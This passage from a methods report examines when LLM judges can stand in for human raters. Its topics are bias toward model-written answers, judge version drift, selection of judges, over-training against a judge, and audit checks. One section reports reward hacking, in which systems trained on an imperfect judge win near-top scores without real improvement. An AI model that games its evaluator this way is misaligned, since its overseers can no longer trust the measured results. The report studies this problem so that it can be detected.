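The winning rates are weak evidence that the judges were worse on model-written solutions. Each reviewer graded only 7 to 11 of these, compared with 13 to 21 human-written ones in each test, so the judges had less chance of passing. Opus was at least as close to the other reviewers as one reviewer was on 78% of the nine solutions that reviewer graded, but still narrowly missed a win. Opus's average advantage probability was higher on model-written solutions than on human-written ones (about 0.64 compared with 0.54), while GPT-5.4-mini's was lower (0.41 compared with 0.62). Even the passes are uncertain, and Nagl and colleagues describe them as promising rather than established.

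The score differences are stronger evidence that a judge can behave differently on the two kinds of work. Gemini's scores exceeded the reviewers' by about 11 points more on model-written solutions than on human-written ones, a difference of more than three standard errors. If Gemini compared a person's solution with a model's and chose as its scores imply, it would tend to favour the model's. Subtracting the excess measured on human-written solutions from all of Gemini's scores would remove less than half of the excess on model-written ones.

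GPT-5.4-mini was not noticeably more generous to either kind of solution. But Nagl and colleagues use it mostly to grade solutions by models, the kind on which it failed. Their ranking of 12 models hardly changed when they used the other judges. This is some evidence that the order is right, though judges can share errors.

### When the judge changes

A team may replace its judge with a newer model, or the provider may update the model without changing its name. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* examined how replacing the judge affects pairwise accuracy. It compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax, with two other models as references. The table shows the smallest and largest Qwen3 models and the most accurate judge on each collection of human-labelled pairs.

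| Collection | Pairs | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Most accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, with deliberately difficult pairs | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM, with general instructions | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |

A larger model was much better on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM, and no judge was best on all three collections. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant improvements between neighbouring models were from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 4B, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points.

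This suggests that a minor update will often leave accuracy about the same, but equally accurate judges can still produce different win rates. If last month's version made 20 errors on 100 pairs, ten in favour of each system, and this month's makes 20 that all favour system A, A will seem to have improved by 20 points.

Changes in a judge's severity cause the same confusion with scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays and 11 of them grade 1,400 English ones. It compared five pairs of older and newer models. In all five pairs, the two models gave the Portuguese essays different average scores, by up to 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. In four pairs, the models also differed in how well they agreed with human scores. One of the older models became unavailable during the study.

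If a new version of the judge is harsher or more lenient by the same amount on every answer, this need not affect a comparison of two answers scored by the same version. It does distort a comparison of this year's scores with last year's if the judge changed in between. The safest solution is to have the new judge rate the old answers again, if the team has kept them.

### Choosing the judge that passes

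Teams often try several models and prompts and keep one that passes. This is a problem when they choose and test on the same items. Trying different prompts is reasonable in itself, because the prompt can change the result greatly. On LGBTeen, the dataset on emotional support, GPT-4o's average winning rate fell from 0.55 with plain instructions to 0.03 when Calderon and colleagues added four examples, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

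Suppose five judges are all just bad enough that they should fail, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, or about 23%

Real attempts are correlated, because they use the same items and human ratings, and similar models make similar picks. If the sample happens to contain pairs on which one judge does unusually well, a similar judge will probably do well too. At the extreme, five judges that always pass or fail together have a 5% chance of a false pass, the same as one judge. The true risk will usually be between 5% and 23%. It grows with the number of attempts, and trying several prompts for each judge and keeping the best, as the AltRA-Test experiments did, adds attempts.

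Choosing the judge that scores highest also overstates how often it agrees with people. If five judges each truly agree with people on 70% of pairs, and the researcher tests each on a separate sample of 100 pairs, the highest of the five scores will be about 75% on average.

As with a tuned judge, the simplest remedy is to run the test once on a fresh set of items. With three raters and 100 pairs, this requires another 300 human verdicts. To avoid collecting more verdicts, the researcher can instead divide the 5% by the number of attempts, so that each of five judges has to pass at the 1% level. This keeps the risk of any false pass at or below 5% however closely the attempts are related, but good judges will fail more often. The researcher also has to count every attempt, including prompts tried briefly and abandoned.

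A fresh set of cases is no longer fresh once a team has revised the prompt repeatedly to make the judge pass on it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on automatic prompt revision in commercial use, recommends keeping a fixed set of cases out of the revision process. Wahi's system raises a warning when results improve on the cases used for revision but not on the held-out cases.

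### Training a system on the judge's verdicts

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train the system it evaluates. The training makes the system produce more of the answers the judge prefers. Some of those answers are better, but the judge prefers others only because of its errors. A test on answers from before the training does not cover this new mix of answers.

Even a single round of selection has this effect. Suppose a system writes 16 answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the chosen answer's score is 2.5 standard deviations of true quality above the mean, but half of that lead is error. The measured improvement is therefore twice the true one, even though the judge's errors average zero over all the answers.

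In this example quality still rises, but with repeated training it can eventually fall. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained systems against an imperfect model of preferences. With enough training, performance could decline, as measured by a stronger model that served as the standard.

A better judge may delay or prevent this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained some systems with judges that reasoned before answering and others with judges that did not. Both kinds of judge eventually gave the systems they trained almost the highest possible scores. But a separate, larger judge rated the systems trained with reasoning judges as improved and the others as poor. The training judges' scores therefore could not distinguish success from failure. Because the larger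 judge was also a model, the experiment does not establish that people would have preferred the improved systems' answers.

Repeatedly updating the judge with new human feedback also slows the decline, but each update helps less than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends a final evaluation that includes human judgments not used in training. For a substitution test, this means having people rate answers sampled from the trained system, with new ratings after each round of training.

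### Retests, audits and version records

Defenders can answer many of these objections by checking the judge again while it is in use. The available checks detect different problems.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the judge's version and prompt | Announced changes to the judge | Updates under the same name | Very little |
| Run the judge again on a fixed set of pairs | Changes in the judge | New kinds of questions and answers | One set of human labels, then judge calls |
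| Repeat the substitution test on new pairs | Loss of agreement compared with people, whatever the cause | Problems that arise between tests | Several human verdicts per pair each time |
| Have people rate a random share of current pairs | Loss of agreement on the pairs now in use | Small declines and rare errors | Human verdicts for as long as the judge is in use |

A version record should also include the order of the answers, the treatment of ties, and what the software does when it cannot read a verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* recommends reporting these details because any of them can change a result. Without the record, a team whose scores change may not be able to tell why.

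Rescoring a fixed set of items helps to show whether scores changed because the chatbot got worse or because the judge changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a set with human labels collected before monitoring starts. If the chatbot gets worse, its new answers receive lower scores, but the judge's scores on the fixed items stay the same. If the judge changes, both can move. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, while detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays.

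Pairwise verdicts contain less information than scores, so a small fixed set of pairs is less useful than a set of scored items. If a new version changes one verdict in ten, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 verdicts will change. A changed verdict can show that the judge is different, provided that it normally repeats its verdicts, but not whether it is worse. Even with 100 pairs, seven verdicts might change for the worse and three for the better, a split that could easily be due to chance.

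People have to rate some of the current material to find out whether the judge still suits it. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that has people review about 300 explanations a week. The sample includes explanations that the judge accepted, sent for revision or rejected, with extra weight on newer products. This makes new problems easier to find, but the team has to adjust for the weighting when estimating overall agreement. The reviewers also found recurring faults that had little effect on the agreement figures but led the team to revise its guidelines. After such a revision, the old labels on a fixed set may no longer reflect what the team wants.

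A sample of 300 pairs is large enough to detect a serious decline in agreement but not a modest one. If agreement falls from 80% to 70% between two samples of that size, the drop is nearly three standard errors. A fall to 75% is only about 1.5, so the team would need to combine several weeks of ratings to detect it. With 100 pairs in each sample, even the 10-point drop is only about 1.6 standard errors.

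The audit should include decisions based on the judge alone, because nobody would otherwise notice if those got worse. Schultzberg makes this point about product changes that a team releases on the judge's scores without an A/B test. These changes can stop helping users while the A/B tests that the team still runs look normal. Schultzberg recommends A/B testing a random share of the changes that would pass on the judge's scores and, if necessary, some that would fail. This delays some good releases and exposes some users to changes that the team would have dropped.

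Frequent retesting also produces false alarms. A good judge with a 90% chance of passing each test has about a 72% chance of failing at least one of 12 monthly tests. After a failure, the team should check how far agreement fell and have people rate more pairs before replacing the judge. But if the team repeats the test until the judge passes, a judge that should fail has a 5% chance of passing each time, and about a 46% chance of passing at least once in 12 attempts.
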